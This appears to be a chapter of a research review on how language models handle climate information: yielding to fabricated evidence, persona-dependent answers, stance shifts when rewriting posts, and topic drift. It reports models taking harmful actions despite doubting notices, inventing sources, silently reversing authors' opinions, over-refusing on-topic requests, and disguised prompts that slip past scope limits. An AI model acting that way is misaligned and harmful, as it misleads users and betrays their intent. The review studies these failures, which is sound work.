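A document that appears to support a false claim is harder for a model to reject than a bare objection, because it gives the model a reason to change its answer. In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 4,800 false claims with fabricated supporting evidence. The claims came from eight fields, including health, technology and sports, and ranged from obvious falsehoods to subtle distortions of real news. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

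All the models tended to disbelieve the claims when they weren't shown the evidence. Seeing it raised GPT-5's average rating from 1.94 to 3.91 for the subtle distortions and from 1.19 to 2.86 for the obvious falsehoods, though 2.86 is still on the side of disbelief. In the hardest setting, which combined the subtlest claims with the most convincing evidence, the models' accuracy fell by 43.8 to 82.5 percent.

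These are relative losses, so they aren't directly comparable with the falls of 31 to 35 percentage points in the climate study. A model that recognised 80 of 100 false claims would recognise 45 after a loss of 43.8 percent and 14 after a loss of 82.5 percent. For a model that started at 90 percent, a fall of 31 to 35 points is a relative loss of 34 to 39 percent. The fabricated evidence therefore seems to have reduced performance more than the climate challenges did, though the questions and models were different.

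Human experts also found the evidence credible in 89.5 percent of cases. A reader who sees apparently sound evidence for an unfamiliar claim should believe it somewhat more, and we can't tell from ratings of false claims alone whether a model is responding sensibly in this way or being gullible. The danger is probably greatest for recent or local events, such as last week's flood, because a model has little information about them to check a false report against.

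A model's rating of a document's credibility may also be a poor guide to what it does next. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices and simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages. The models first rated each notice's credibility and then received a request to act on it. Even when they had rated a notice untrustworthy, they carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers left out the rating, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. These tasks differ from writing an article, but a model that calls a document doubtful when asked might still repeat its claims in a summary.

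### Two users, seven questions

A model's answers may also depend on who the user appears to be. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), by the campaign group Global Witness, describes a test of ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok around the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. Researchers introduced themselves to each chatbot as one of two invented people, without mentioning climate change. The conventional persona liked scientists, accepted that Covid-19 was real, did not think vaccines were dangerous, and trusted institutions and mainstream media. The conspiracy-minded persona disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 was not real and vaccines were dangerous, and preferred online influencers.

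Both personas then asked each chatbot the same seven questions in the same order. They asked what would interest them about the conference, whether to worry more about the climate or the economy, and whom they could trust to tell the truth about climate. They asked for two social media posts that would get a lot of engagement, one about climate and one about the conference. Finally, they asked whether to keep using the chatbot despite its energy and water use, and whether to support the presence of oil and gas companies at the conference.

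All three chatbots gave the conventional persona reasonably balanced and reliable information, as The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports. They treated the other persona very differently:

- Meta AI gave it much the same answers.
- ChatGPT told it that scientists agree on human-caused climate change and recommended climate scientists, but added some well-known contrarians with warnings about their reliability. It also listed "is the sky getting warmer" among the questions behind the conference, as if this were still open.
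- Grok called the climate crisis "uncertain" and recommended "climate truth-tellers", including people whom the fact-checking organisation DeSmog lists as spreading misinformation. It also cited a United Nations projection of food shortages under net zero policies that Global Witness could not find. When it drafted posts, it offered to add "more violent imagery".

Some of this adjustment is harmless. ChatGPT suggested that the sceptical persona might want to know who benefits from the conference's decisions, which is a fair question and doesn't require any false statement. But a projection that appears to be invented is factual drift, whoever the reader is.

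The persona's own words may explain part of the difference in recommendations. Someone who says they trust online influencers and then asks whom to trust is nearly asking for influencers. Testing a third persona who distrusted scientists but named no preferred sources would show how much the chatbots inferred about climate views. Global Witness also doesn't describe any repeat runs. The questions were asked in one conversation, so an early answer could have influenced all the later ones, which makes each chatbot's seven answers closer to one observation than to seven. The test shows that these chatbots could produce such answers in late 2025, but not how often they did or whether current versions still do.

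### When the user is right

In nearly all of these tests, the user or the evidence is wrong, so a model that never changed its answers would get perfect marks for resisting pressure. It would still be a bad model, because users are sometimes right. For example, models sometimes make up references. If a user looks for a made-up paper and reports finding nothing, the model should withdraw the reference.

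A fair test therefore needs two rates. Let h be the share of correct answers that a model keeps when the user wrongly objects, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the user rightly objects. If a share r of all objections are right, the model's accuracy after an objection is

A = r·c + (1 − r)·h

Take one model that keeps 65 percent of its correct answers and corrects 95 percent of its mistakes, and another that never changes anything.

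| Share of objections that are right | Yielding model (h = 0.65, c = 0.95) | Stubborn model (h = 1, c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 90% |
| 27% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |

Whether a model does better by keeping or changing its answer when a user objects depends on how often such objections are right. A model that rarely changes its answer does better on topics where few objections are right, such as the human cause of warming, while one that changes its answer readily does better on dates, figures and references, where the user may well have the source open.

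Press accounts of the climate experiment give a rough idea of h, the share of correct answers a model keeps when challenged, but mention no test with users who were right, so c, the share of mistakes it corrects, is unknown. A model that keeps 65 percent of its correct answers might correct 95 percent of its mistakes, which would mean it can often tell a good objection from a bad one. Or it might correct only 35 percent, which would mean it changes about a third of its answers whether or not the user is right. Both models would lose the same number of points in the experiment, so the score can't distinguish them. Training that makes a model firmer could help the first on settled findings, but it wouldn't help the second recognise a good objection.

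In the last column of Zhang and colleagues' results, o3 adopted the user's suggestion on 5 of the 161 graduate questions it had answered correctly and 19 of the 37 it had answered incorrectly. Qwen2.5-7B adopted it every time in both cases. Because the suggestions were always wrong, these results offer a clue about c but don't measure it.

The same study shows how training a model to resist wrong objections could also make it less willing to accept correct ones, without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on 11,190 conversations in which the user wrongly objects and the model explains why it will not change its answer. Before training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, gave up 45 percent of its right answers on the school questions. After training, it gave up 1 percent. The share of its wrong answers that it swapped for the user's suggestion also fell, from 90 to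 23 percent. This counts as an improvement on the test because the suggestions were wrong too. The model might have resisted correct suggestions as well. The researchers write that the models still respond to valid feedback, but their pressure tests contain only wrong suggestions.

Kanaan and colleagues included the missing comparison in their study of tool use. They paired each of 196 false notices with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation, and tested the effect of warning the models about misinformation. The table shows how often three of the five models acted on each kind of notice before and after the warning.

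| Model | False notices | Genuine notices | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 21 → 25 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 27 → 40 points |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 60 → 41 points |

The warning worked very well against false notices for Gemini-3.6-Flash, but the model also stopped carrying out nearly half of the legitimate requests it had handled before. Overall, it distinguished false notices from genuine ones less well with the warning than without it, while Gemma-2-27B distinguished them better.

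A climate test could use the same design. For every correct answer that the simulated user disputes, the tester would include a wrong one. The user would dispute the wrong answer in the same words and with the same claim to expertise, and then with genuine evidence. Wrong answers are scarce on textbook questions, and a model with 90 percent accuracy would need about 1,000 questions to produce 100 of them. The tester could instead insert wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had written them, but a model may defend its own mistakes differently, so at least some of the errors should be its own.

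## How drafting and rewriting shift the stance of a text

People who ask a model to polish a post usually want better wording for the same opinion. Models often change the opinion as well, even when the prompt tells them to keep it.

### Measuring a change of stance

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 study by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, tested nine models on 13 contested topics. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

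The models rewrote Twitter posts on six topics, including climate change. They also turned one-sentence arguments from the web into posts on eight topics, including nuclear energy. Both sets of topics included abortion. The system prompt told the models to keep the user's "voice and meaning". For the Twitter posts, the user prompt asked for an improved, a more engaging or a more polished version. Each model answered each of these three prompts five times, producing 15 rewrites of every post.

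To score the texts, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic, each with a different embedding model. A classifier compares a text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and with the average of those against. It then turns the two cosine similarities into a score:

x = e^(f/T) / (e^(f/T) + e^(a/T))

Here f is the similarity to the "in favour" average, a is the similarity to the "against" average, and T sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. The final score is an average over the five classifiers, weighted towards the more accurate ones, and runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On climate, "in favour" means acknowledging that climate change is a real concern.

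The bias, β, is the score of the rewrite minus the score of the original. For example, a wry post by a feminist about seeming "ugly" scored 0.704. Llama-3.1-8B's rewrite kept the author's side of the argument but lost the irony, describing the author as "unapologetically beautiful". The rewrite scored 0.965, so β was 0.261.

A model that simply made every post more emphatic would push favourable posts up and unfavourable ones down. To separate this from a lean in one direction, the researchers used equal numbers of posts from each side and fitted a mixed-effects model:

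β = average bias + effect of the original stance + effect of the post + effect of the prompt + error

The last two effects account for the fact that rewrites of the same post, or from the same prompt, tend to shift in similar ways. If favourable posts rise by 0.10 and unfavourable ones fall by 0.10, the average bias is zero. If favourable posts rise by 0.15 and unfavourable ones rise by 0.05, the average bias is 0.10.

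For gemma-3-12b-it, the 95 percent interval for the average bias excluded zero on all six Twitter topics. The bias was towards "in favour" on all but atheism. Other models showed a similar pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias.

### Posts that changed sides

One of the Twitter posts read "@UN ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax" and scored 0.207. Ministral-3-8B's rewrite cited "new research" on thinning Arctic ice, called it alarming and ended with "#ClimateAction". It scored 0.974, a shift of 0.767. The model turned the sarcasm into sincere alarm and dropped the hashtag that signaled it. It also cited research that the original post didn't mention and that the model probably made up.

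The study's main analysis excludes such reversals, where a rewrite crosses 0.5, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their views. This is reasonable for someone polishing a single post, but less so for an organisation that rewrites hundreds of texts automatically and may not compare the versions. The overall pattern held when the researchers included the reversals.

The reversal rates are in the appendix. The climate rates are for improving Twitter posts and the nuclear rates are for turning arguments into posts, so they aren't directly comparable.

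| Model | Climate: against → in favour | Climate: in favour → against | Nuclear: against → in favour | Nuclear: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 56.7% | 6.4% | 27.3% | 0.5% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 53.7% | 3.9% | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 50.1% | 3.5% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 1.5% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.7% | 4.1% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 3.3% | 14.8% | 1.1% |
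| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.5% | 2.1% | 18.4% | 1.2% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 14.9% | 0.6% | 10.8% | 1.6% |

Even gpt-5.6-luna, which reversed the fewest sceptical climate posts, turned about one rewrite in seven into support. But the climate rates are based on only about 26 sceptical posts, out of 564 climate posts in a stance-detection dataset published in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016). If all 15 rewrites of a post tended to change sides together, the 95 percent interval for the reversal rate would run from about 38 to 74 percent for gemma-3-12b-it and from 6 to 33 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. The nuclear figures are more precise because the researchers could use up to 200 arguments from each side.

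The scoring may also have introduced errors. The classifiers labelled 92 percent of the human climate posts correctly, slightly below the 93 percent they would have got by always answering "in favour". The reported accuracy and F1 score together imply that they labelled every sceptical post correctly and mislabelled 29 of the 335 supportive ones as sceptical, so a tendency to call texts supportive doesn't explain the reversals. It is uncertain how well the classifiers work on polished rewrites, which differ in style from the posts they were trained on. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would be a useful check.

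### What predicts the direction

The researchers also tested whether models shift texts towards their own opinions. They asked each model to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored it on the same scale. The correlation between these opinions and the bias in rewriting was a moderate 0.41, which means that one accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the other.

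Atheism is the clearest exception. The models' own statements favoured it, but their rewrites tended to move posts against it. For example, gemma-3-12b-it turned a post arguing that Jesus "wasn't real" into a tribute to a story that "continues to inspire and challenge us today". The death penalty is also unusual, because rewrites changed posts from support to opposition far more often than the reverse. On Donald Trump, most models reversed posts at similar rates in both directions. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

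The exceptions suggest that part of the bias may come from tone. When asked for something polished or engaging, models may replace mockery and anger with warmth. This could make a hostile post about climate, feminism or abortion sound supportive, and make a jibe at religion in a post about atheism sound devotional. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that an instruction can shift the bias. When the system prompt began by telling gemma-3-12b-it that it supported conservative views, the model's lean in favour of abortion weakened, and stronger wording reversed it.

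### Whether light editing or the author's eye can help

Asking only for corrections doesn't reliably prevent a change of meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by three models, which used feedback from a human expert. The 86 essays were about self-driving cars and were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models' revisions moved further from the originals than the students' did, and most of the models' revisions moved in a common direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

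In one example, Claude Haiku was asked to correct a student's grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for such cars. Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the reason now contradicted. An editor checking only grammar would have missed this. The researchers measured the overall shift with embeddings, which also change when harmless edits are made to the wording, so this example is in some ways better evidence than the average.

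In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker views to begin with. A neutral essay on a question like this does little harm, but the same shift toward neutrality in an essay on the cause of global warming would be false balance.

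In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing who had used it. Readers found writers more opinionated when they had used AI, whereas Abdulhai's heavy users became more neutral. The direction of the shift appears to depend on the task and on how much the model writes.

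The writers still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about the distortions, though they objected to many of them. When the researchers used their data to train reward models that reduced the distortions, writers accepted the resulting text less often. An author's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite has kept the author's opinion.

Small shifts may also add up when many people use the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which people keep some of their original opinion and take the rest from what others post, after a model has edited the posts. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, the final shift in average opinion is

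final shift = (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × one-off bias

Here λ is the weight that people give to their original opinion, and m is the share of a person's opinion that survives editing. With λ at 0.1 and m at 0.9, the final shift is 4.7 times the bias of a single round of edits, because readers absorb the altered opinions and the model then alters their posts too. With λ at 0.6 and the same m, the shift is 0.6 times the single-round bias. In simulations on real networks, with 60 percent of users adopting the tool, the shift on abortion reached 8.9 times the single-round bias. No one has confirmed this on a live network, and users who reject distorted edits would weaken the effect.

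### One line in Grok's instructions

The same researchers audited a feature on X called "Explain this post", in which Grok adds context to posts. They chose 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and ran each through Grok five times with the instructions X had published. Every run produced three claims, for a total of 1,170, and GPT-5.4 judged which side each claim supported.

For posts supporting abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims backed the post and 10 percent opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, a majority of its claims backed the post and 4 percent opposed it. After allowing for repeated runs, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with an interval of 9 to 38.

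X's instructions contained four guidelines. The researchers removed each in turn and found that only one produced the slant, a request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". "Based" is online slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think. The gap in support was 20 points wider with this guideline in place, and neither bias was statistically significant without it. The same sentence also included an instruction to "remain objective", which evidently did not prevent the slant.

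Another guideline, to include scientific studies and data, led to fewer neutral claims and more claims that supported one side. Requesting evidence therefore doesn't always make a text more balanced.

The audit is persuasive about the cause of the slant because the researchers changed one line at a time. It is less informative about scale because the posts were all about abortion and dated from 2016, and a model did the judging. The result also can't show that Grok's claims were false, since slant on a value question is a matter of unequal treatment.

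### Grok on climate

In 2025, Grok began to treat the urgency of warming as a matter of "perspective". Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes how a reporter asked Grok 3 three times whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. The first answer was that it depended on perspective, and the second criticized "extreme rhetoric on both sides". The third was that the planet would endure but people and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks, which many scientists would accept. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes.

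Some of Grok's caution is defensible, because "urgent" is partly a judgement about values. But Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French nonprofit Data for Good, said that Grok made misleading claims about 10 percent of the time, including old arguments about solar cycles and natural variability, and that no other major model did so. The article doesn't describe the questions used to produce that figure.

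The cause is uncertain. NCSE's *What We're Up Against* reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who has tested chatbots for years and noticed the change from earlier versions, speculated that xAI had programmed Grok to give both sides. According to the reporter, the explanation that xAI wanted political neutrality came from Grok itself, and Grok's own explanation is weak evidence about its training. xAI did not reply to questions. Grok also draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common. Czopek (2025) reports that xAI changed the public instructions again in July 2025, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Nobody seems to have measured how that affected its climate answers.

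Global Witness found no outright climate denial in an earlier test of four chatbots, including Grok, though some repeated oil companies' claims, according to D+C. In the group's later test with two personas, Grok used the phrases "globalist parasites" and "genocide by policy" when writing about the COP30 conference, as quoted in Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025). The conspiracy-minded persona may explain the difference as much as any change in Grok does. The 2026 audit tested a newer version of Grok, but only on abortion, so it doesn't show how Grok now answers questions about climate.

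In 2025, climate contrarians circulated a paper credited to Grok that rejected human-caused warming, and used Grok's supposed neutrality to promote it. Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial* reports that researchers disputed both the paper's references and the idea that a model's authorship made it neutral.

### Which causes and remedies get in

Omissions can also slant a text. Hamish van der Ven and students at the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots the same questions about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. johansen.se's *AI is bad for the environment* (2025), a repost of van der Ven's account, describes answers that obscured the responsibility of powerful organisations and favoured cautious, gradual remedies.

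The chatbots stressed what governments should do and played down businesses and investors, according to Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*. They relied on Western science and largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge. They often recommended public awareness and education. This surprised researcher Van der Ven, who is quoted in Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* as citing "overwhelming evidence" that awareness doesn't work. Newer chatbots were no better than older ones, though all are now out of date.

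These criticisms should be judged separately. Whether awareness campaigns cut emissions is a factual question, and a text that recommends them without evidence is flawed. The choice between gradual reform and upheaval depends largely on values, so a chatbot that proposed only radical change would be as selective as one that proposed only gradual reform. The omission of investors is easier to judge, because a reader who asks who causes deforestation needs to know who finances it.

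The models can cover some of this when prompted. Borah and colleagues told models to analyse climate posts for justice, underlying causes or practical action. Most scored relatively well on justice and causes and worse on action, although the scoring was automatic. An editor can list the groups and remedies an answer should consider, then check which are missing.

### Keeping faith with the author or the evidence

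The rewritten hoax post is closer to climate science than the original, and some people would call that an improvement. A model that polishes a false claim makes it more persuasive, and a popular model may do this for many users. *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of about 2.5 million writing requests for measuring political bias, argues that people would want models to have a consistent stance on some issues.

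The argument against reversing a post's stance in a rewrite is that the author asked to keep the meaning. Publishing the rewrite gives readers a false impression of the author's opinion. If models made many sceptical posts supportive, a researcher who studied those posts would overestimate public agreement. The developers' own rules against steering users also support this argument.

The rewriting study offers little evidence that models are correcting errors. The science doesn't settle whether to build nuclear plants, yet models turned between 9 and 29 percent of the arguments against nuclear energy that they rewrote into arguments for it. Even on climate, rewriting added research to the hoax post that its author never cited. The shift towards climate science seems to reflect, at least partly, a general tendency that happens to agree with the evidence on this subject.

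A model can avoid much of the conflict between accuracy and faithfulness to the author by not silently changing a false claim. It can keep the claim in the text and explain separately that it is false, or it can decline the job. The right choice depends on whose view readers will think the text expresses.

| Task | What the text should be faithful to | What to do with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
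| Copyediting, translating or transcribing | The author | Keep it, and point it out separately |
| Polishing a personal post or opinion piece | The author's opinion | Tell the author, who can correct or withdraw it |
| Summarising a disputed document | The document, with clear attribution | Report it as the document's claim, then give the evidence |
| Adding context to someone else's post | The evidence | Leave the post alone and correct it in the context |
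| Writing an explainer, fact sheet or lesson | The evidence | Correct it |

A rewrite should stay closest to the draft when the text is a response to a public consultation, because officials want to know what people think. Fidelity to the draft matters least for a fact sheet, even if an expert wrote the first version, because readers will rely on it for the facts.

Opinion pieces are harder to rewrite because the opinion is the writer's, but the newspaper shares responsibility for the facts. If a columnist argues against a carbon tax, a model should keep the argument as strong as it was. If the column also blames the sun for recent warming, the editor should ask the columnist to remove the claim, and refuse to print it otherwise. Someone other than the columnist should then compare the rewrite with the original, because writers tend to accept a fluent rewrite even when it misrepresents them.

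## How often generated text leaves its subject

Researchers have studied topic drift much less than factual errors, and nobody seems to have published a drift rate for current models writing about climate. The closest study tested models from 2024 on social media posts and didn't report how many of their texts left the subject. Most other tests use biographies, document summaries or customer service conversations.

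A model can leave its subject in at least four ways. The examples are invented.

| What happens | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a nearby question | How much ice have Alpine glaciers lost since 2000? | A forecast of how much they will lose by 2100 |
| A long text wanders | 1,500 words on how warming affects coral reefs | The last third is about plastic in the ocean |
| The model follows the user elsewhere | Someone asks a city's flood-advice chatbot about mortgage rates | The chatbot compares mortgages |
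| A batch of items turns generic | 200 questions that coastal homeowners might ask about flooding | Later items include "Why does climate change matter?" |

A reader has to check an answer against the question to notice that it addresses a related question instead, and has to read many texts from a batch together to notice that they are generic.

### Replies to climate posts

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, had four models (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) respond to social media posts about climate change. They sampled 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit texts, spread evenly over the months so that no single event dominated. In the reply task, the model received only the post. In the continuation task, the prompt told it to imagine that it was the author and expand the text.

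To check whether the output kept to the meaning of the post, the researchers drew 480 texts, 30 from each of 16 combinations of model, platform and task. A Gemini model rated them from 1 to 5 for consistency and faithfulness. Most ratings were high, though the ratings of Claude's texts varied more. A human evaluator reviewed the ratings and agreed with 75 percent of them.

This suggests that the models mostly stayed on topic, but it isn't enough to calculate how often they drifted. Xu and colleagues show the scores only as a histogram and set no cut-off for an off-topic text. If the evaluator reviewed all 480 ratings, about 120 looked wrong, so the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the texts that were actually off-topic. The evaluator also saw each rating before judging it, which probably made agreement more likely. Even if none of the 30 texts from one combination were off-topic, its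 true rate could still be about 10 percent.

The emotions changed much more clearly. A classifier sorted the texts into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. When Gemma continued Reddit texts, 34 percent of the angry ones stayed angry and 38 percent of the fearful ones stayed fearful. When it replied to the texts instead, more than half of those in every emotional category got a neutral reply. Most of the four models' outputs also scored lower than the originals for anger and fear. These scores are the classifier's estimated probability that a text expresses an emotion, so they are only a rough guide to the emotion's strength.

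In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues write that anger and fear increased in most cases, which contradicts their own results. This may be partly because the models made some texts angrier and others calmer. For example, 21 percent of Gemma's replies to Reddit texts expressing disgust were angry. The shift towards neutral replies is the most reliable of these findings. It is framing drift, like the loss of sarcasm in rewritten posts, because a calm reply to a furious post about a flood is still about the flood.

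### Losing part of the question

In a conversation, a model can stay on the subject but lose a condition the user set earlier. Suppose someone asks how much the sea rose between 1993 and 2010, then asks, "And around Bangladesh?" A figure for 1993 to 2024 may be accurate, but it answers a different question. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) introduces ChronoScope, a benchmark of such question chains. Models did well when each question repeated the period, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to carry it over from an earlier turn.

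A model can also drop a concept it was told to include. *DIAL* (2026) tested this by having a model work a given concept into its answers to ten requests in a row. When the prompt named the concept only once, the concept faded from later answers. Repeating it in every turn helped, but by the tenth turn the answers still scored only 1.27 out of 2 for the concept's presence. Adding the DIAL method, which adjusts the model's internal calculations, raised the score to 1.62. Someone questioning a model about one region and period is therefore better off naming both each time, and still checking that the answer uses them.

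### Correct facts first, errors later

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, studied "semantic drift", in which a text moves away from the subject of the prompt and becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful. They had Llama 2 write 500 biographies, split them into individual facts and checked the facts against Wikipedia. Their drift score measures how cleanly the correct facts come before the wrong ones:

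drift score = the highest value, over all k, of ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the remaining facts that are wrong)

In one of the paper's examples, the best place to split the text is after the eighth fact. Up to that point 88 percent of the facts are correct, and after it 78 percent are wrong, so the score is the average of the two, 0.83. A text with all its correct facts first and all its errors last would score 1.

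Llama 2 and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78. This is less severe than it sounds, because the score uses the best possible split, so even facts in random order usually score above one half. When Spataru and colleagues compared the biographies with shuffled versions, they found statistically significant drift in more than 40 percent of the biographies. The score also can't separate topic drift from factual error, because it counts irrelevant facts as wrong. A biography that switches to the person's brother can score the same as one that invents a career for the right person.

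Because errors were concentrated near the end, shortening the text made it more accurate. In Llama 2's full biographies, 45 percent of the facts were correct. Cutting each biography at the point that best separated correct facts from incorrect ones would have raised this to 82 percent, but it would also have discarded 58 percent of the correct facts, and finding that point requires knowing which facts are true. A more practical method generated several alternative biographies and stopped when new sentences became inconsistent with them. It reached 68 percent accuracy and kept 46 percent of the correct facts.

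Stopping early would now gain little, because GPT-4o's longer biographies were only slightly less accurate than its short ones in the later test by Zhao and colleagues. They also report seeing no completely irrelevant statements, although they don't give a count. Outright topic drift is therefore probably rare when a capable model writes a few hundred words about one named subject.

Long summaries may be more of a problem. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided summaries into fifths and measured how well the source document supported the facts in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of documents of about 8,000 tokens, support fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Two of the other three models followed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B did not. In summaries written by people, support dipped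 in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries.

All four models were small and from 2024, and a sentence the source doesn't support may still be on the subject. The most effective of the four remedies was to summarise a document in parts and then merge the results, which raised support in the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. An editor who needs a long summary of an IPCC chapter can easily do the same, section by section. The other three remedies helped less, and one widened the gap between the last fifth and the rest.

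### When the user changes the subject

Whether following the user to a new topic counts as drift depends on the model's job. If someone has finished asking about sea levels and wants a recipe, a general assistant should give them one. A city's flood-advice chatbot should usually decline, because the city hasn't checked what it says about cooking.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models 21 narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments, and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. Another model also rewrote these questions to look like part of the job. An equivalent for the flood chatbot would be "To complete my flood-risk form, I need to know which of these four composers wrote *Fidelio*." The table shows English results for six of the models.

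| Model | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised ones answered | On-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1% | 62.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.7% | 71.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 30.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

The top three rows come closest to a recent rate of topic drift. The models in those rows, since replaced by newer ones, answered 0.1 to 5 percent of the plain off-topic questions and 1 to 37 percent of the disguised ones. The figures cover only this kind of drift. Neither column closely resembles ordinary use, because exam questions are easy to recognise as off-topic and few people disguise their questions on purpose. Real conversations are more likely to slide from one subject to a related one, and the rate of that kind of drift could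 be quite different.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 99.6 percent of the plain off-topic questions, but only 53 percent after it had answered a disguised one.

Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each question, telling the model to focus on its system prompt. With the reminder, GPT-5 refused 73 percent of disguised questions, up from 63 percent, and still accepted 98 percent of on-topic questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 percent of disguised questions, up from 37 percent, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 97 to 57 percent. A chatbot that refuses nearly half of its on-topic questions is of little use, so anyone who adds such a reminder should test it on both kinds of question.

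### Training and steering

Developers can also train a model to recognise digressions. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) generated 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, travel and taxes, and wrote instructions on what the chatbot could discuss in each. They inserted off-topic messages, each followed by a standard refusal, and trained a 43-billion-parameter model on all but the banking conversations, which they kept for testing.

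The model refused 23 percent of the generated off-topic messages before training and 99 percent afterwards. It did worse on messages written by two human experts, refusing 10 percent before training and 75 percent after, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. A version trained on conversations from a different generator reached 95 percent but wrongly refused about 3 percent of the on-topic messages.

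Some of the gain may come from how the refusals were worded. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases the model had been trained to use, such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". A model that steered the user back to the topic in its own words could have counted as a failure, although the instructions asked for the standard reply.

The human messages were harder partly because they changed the subject less abruptly. After a chatbot has booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good novel is obviously off-topic, but a question about Miami's beaches sounds like a natural next step. In a climate conversation, a user might move from how heat pumps cut emissions to which brand to buy. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. A tester needs to distinguish a change of subject from a return to an earlier question. *Don't Shoot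 The Breeze* (Pi, Bagavan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its labels for customer service chats.

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *EnSToM*, compared the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) for pairs of answers, one that declined an off-topic question and one that went along with it. The average difference between them is a steering vector, v. Adding it to the model's activations, h, pushes the model towards declining:

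h′ = h + C × v

With a fixed strength C, Llama 2 7B declined 80 percent of off-topic questions instead of 28 percent, but it answered only 70 percent of on-topic ones instead of 94 percent. EnSToM therefore sets C separately for each question. It uses the entropy H, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. At the layer where the method worked best, off-topic questions produced lower entropy, so it steers harder when H is low:

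C = 1.5 / (1 + e^(5(H − 7.5)))

The model then declined 71 percent of off-topic questions and still answered 90 percent of on-topic ones. The gain on off-topic questions is about ten times the loss on the others, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, the method helps only when more than about 9 percent of questions are off-topic. It would do more harm than good on a public climate chatbot where nearly everyone asks about climate.

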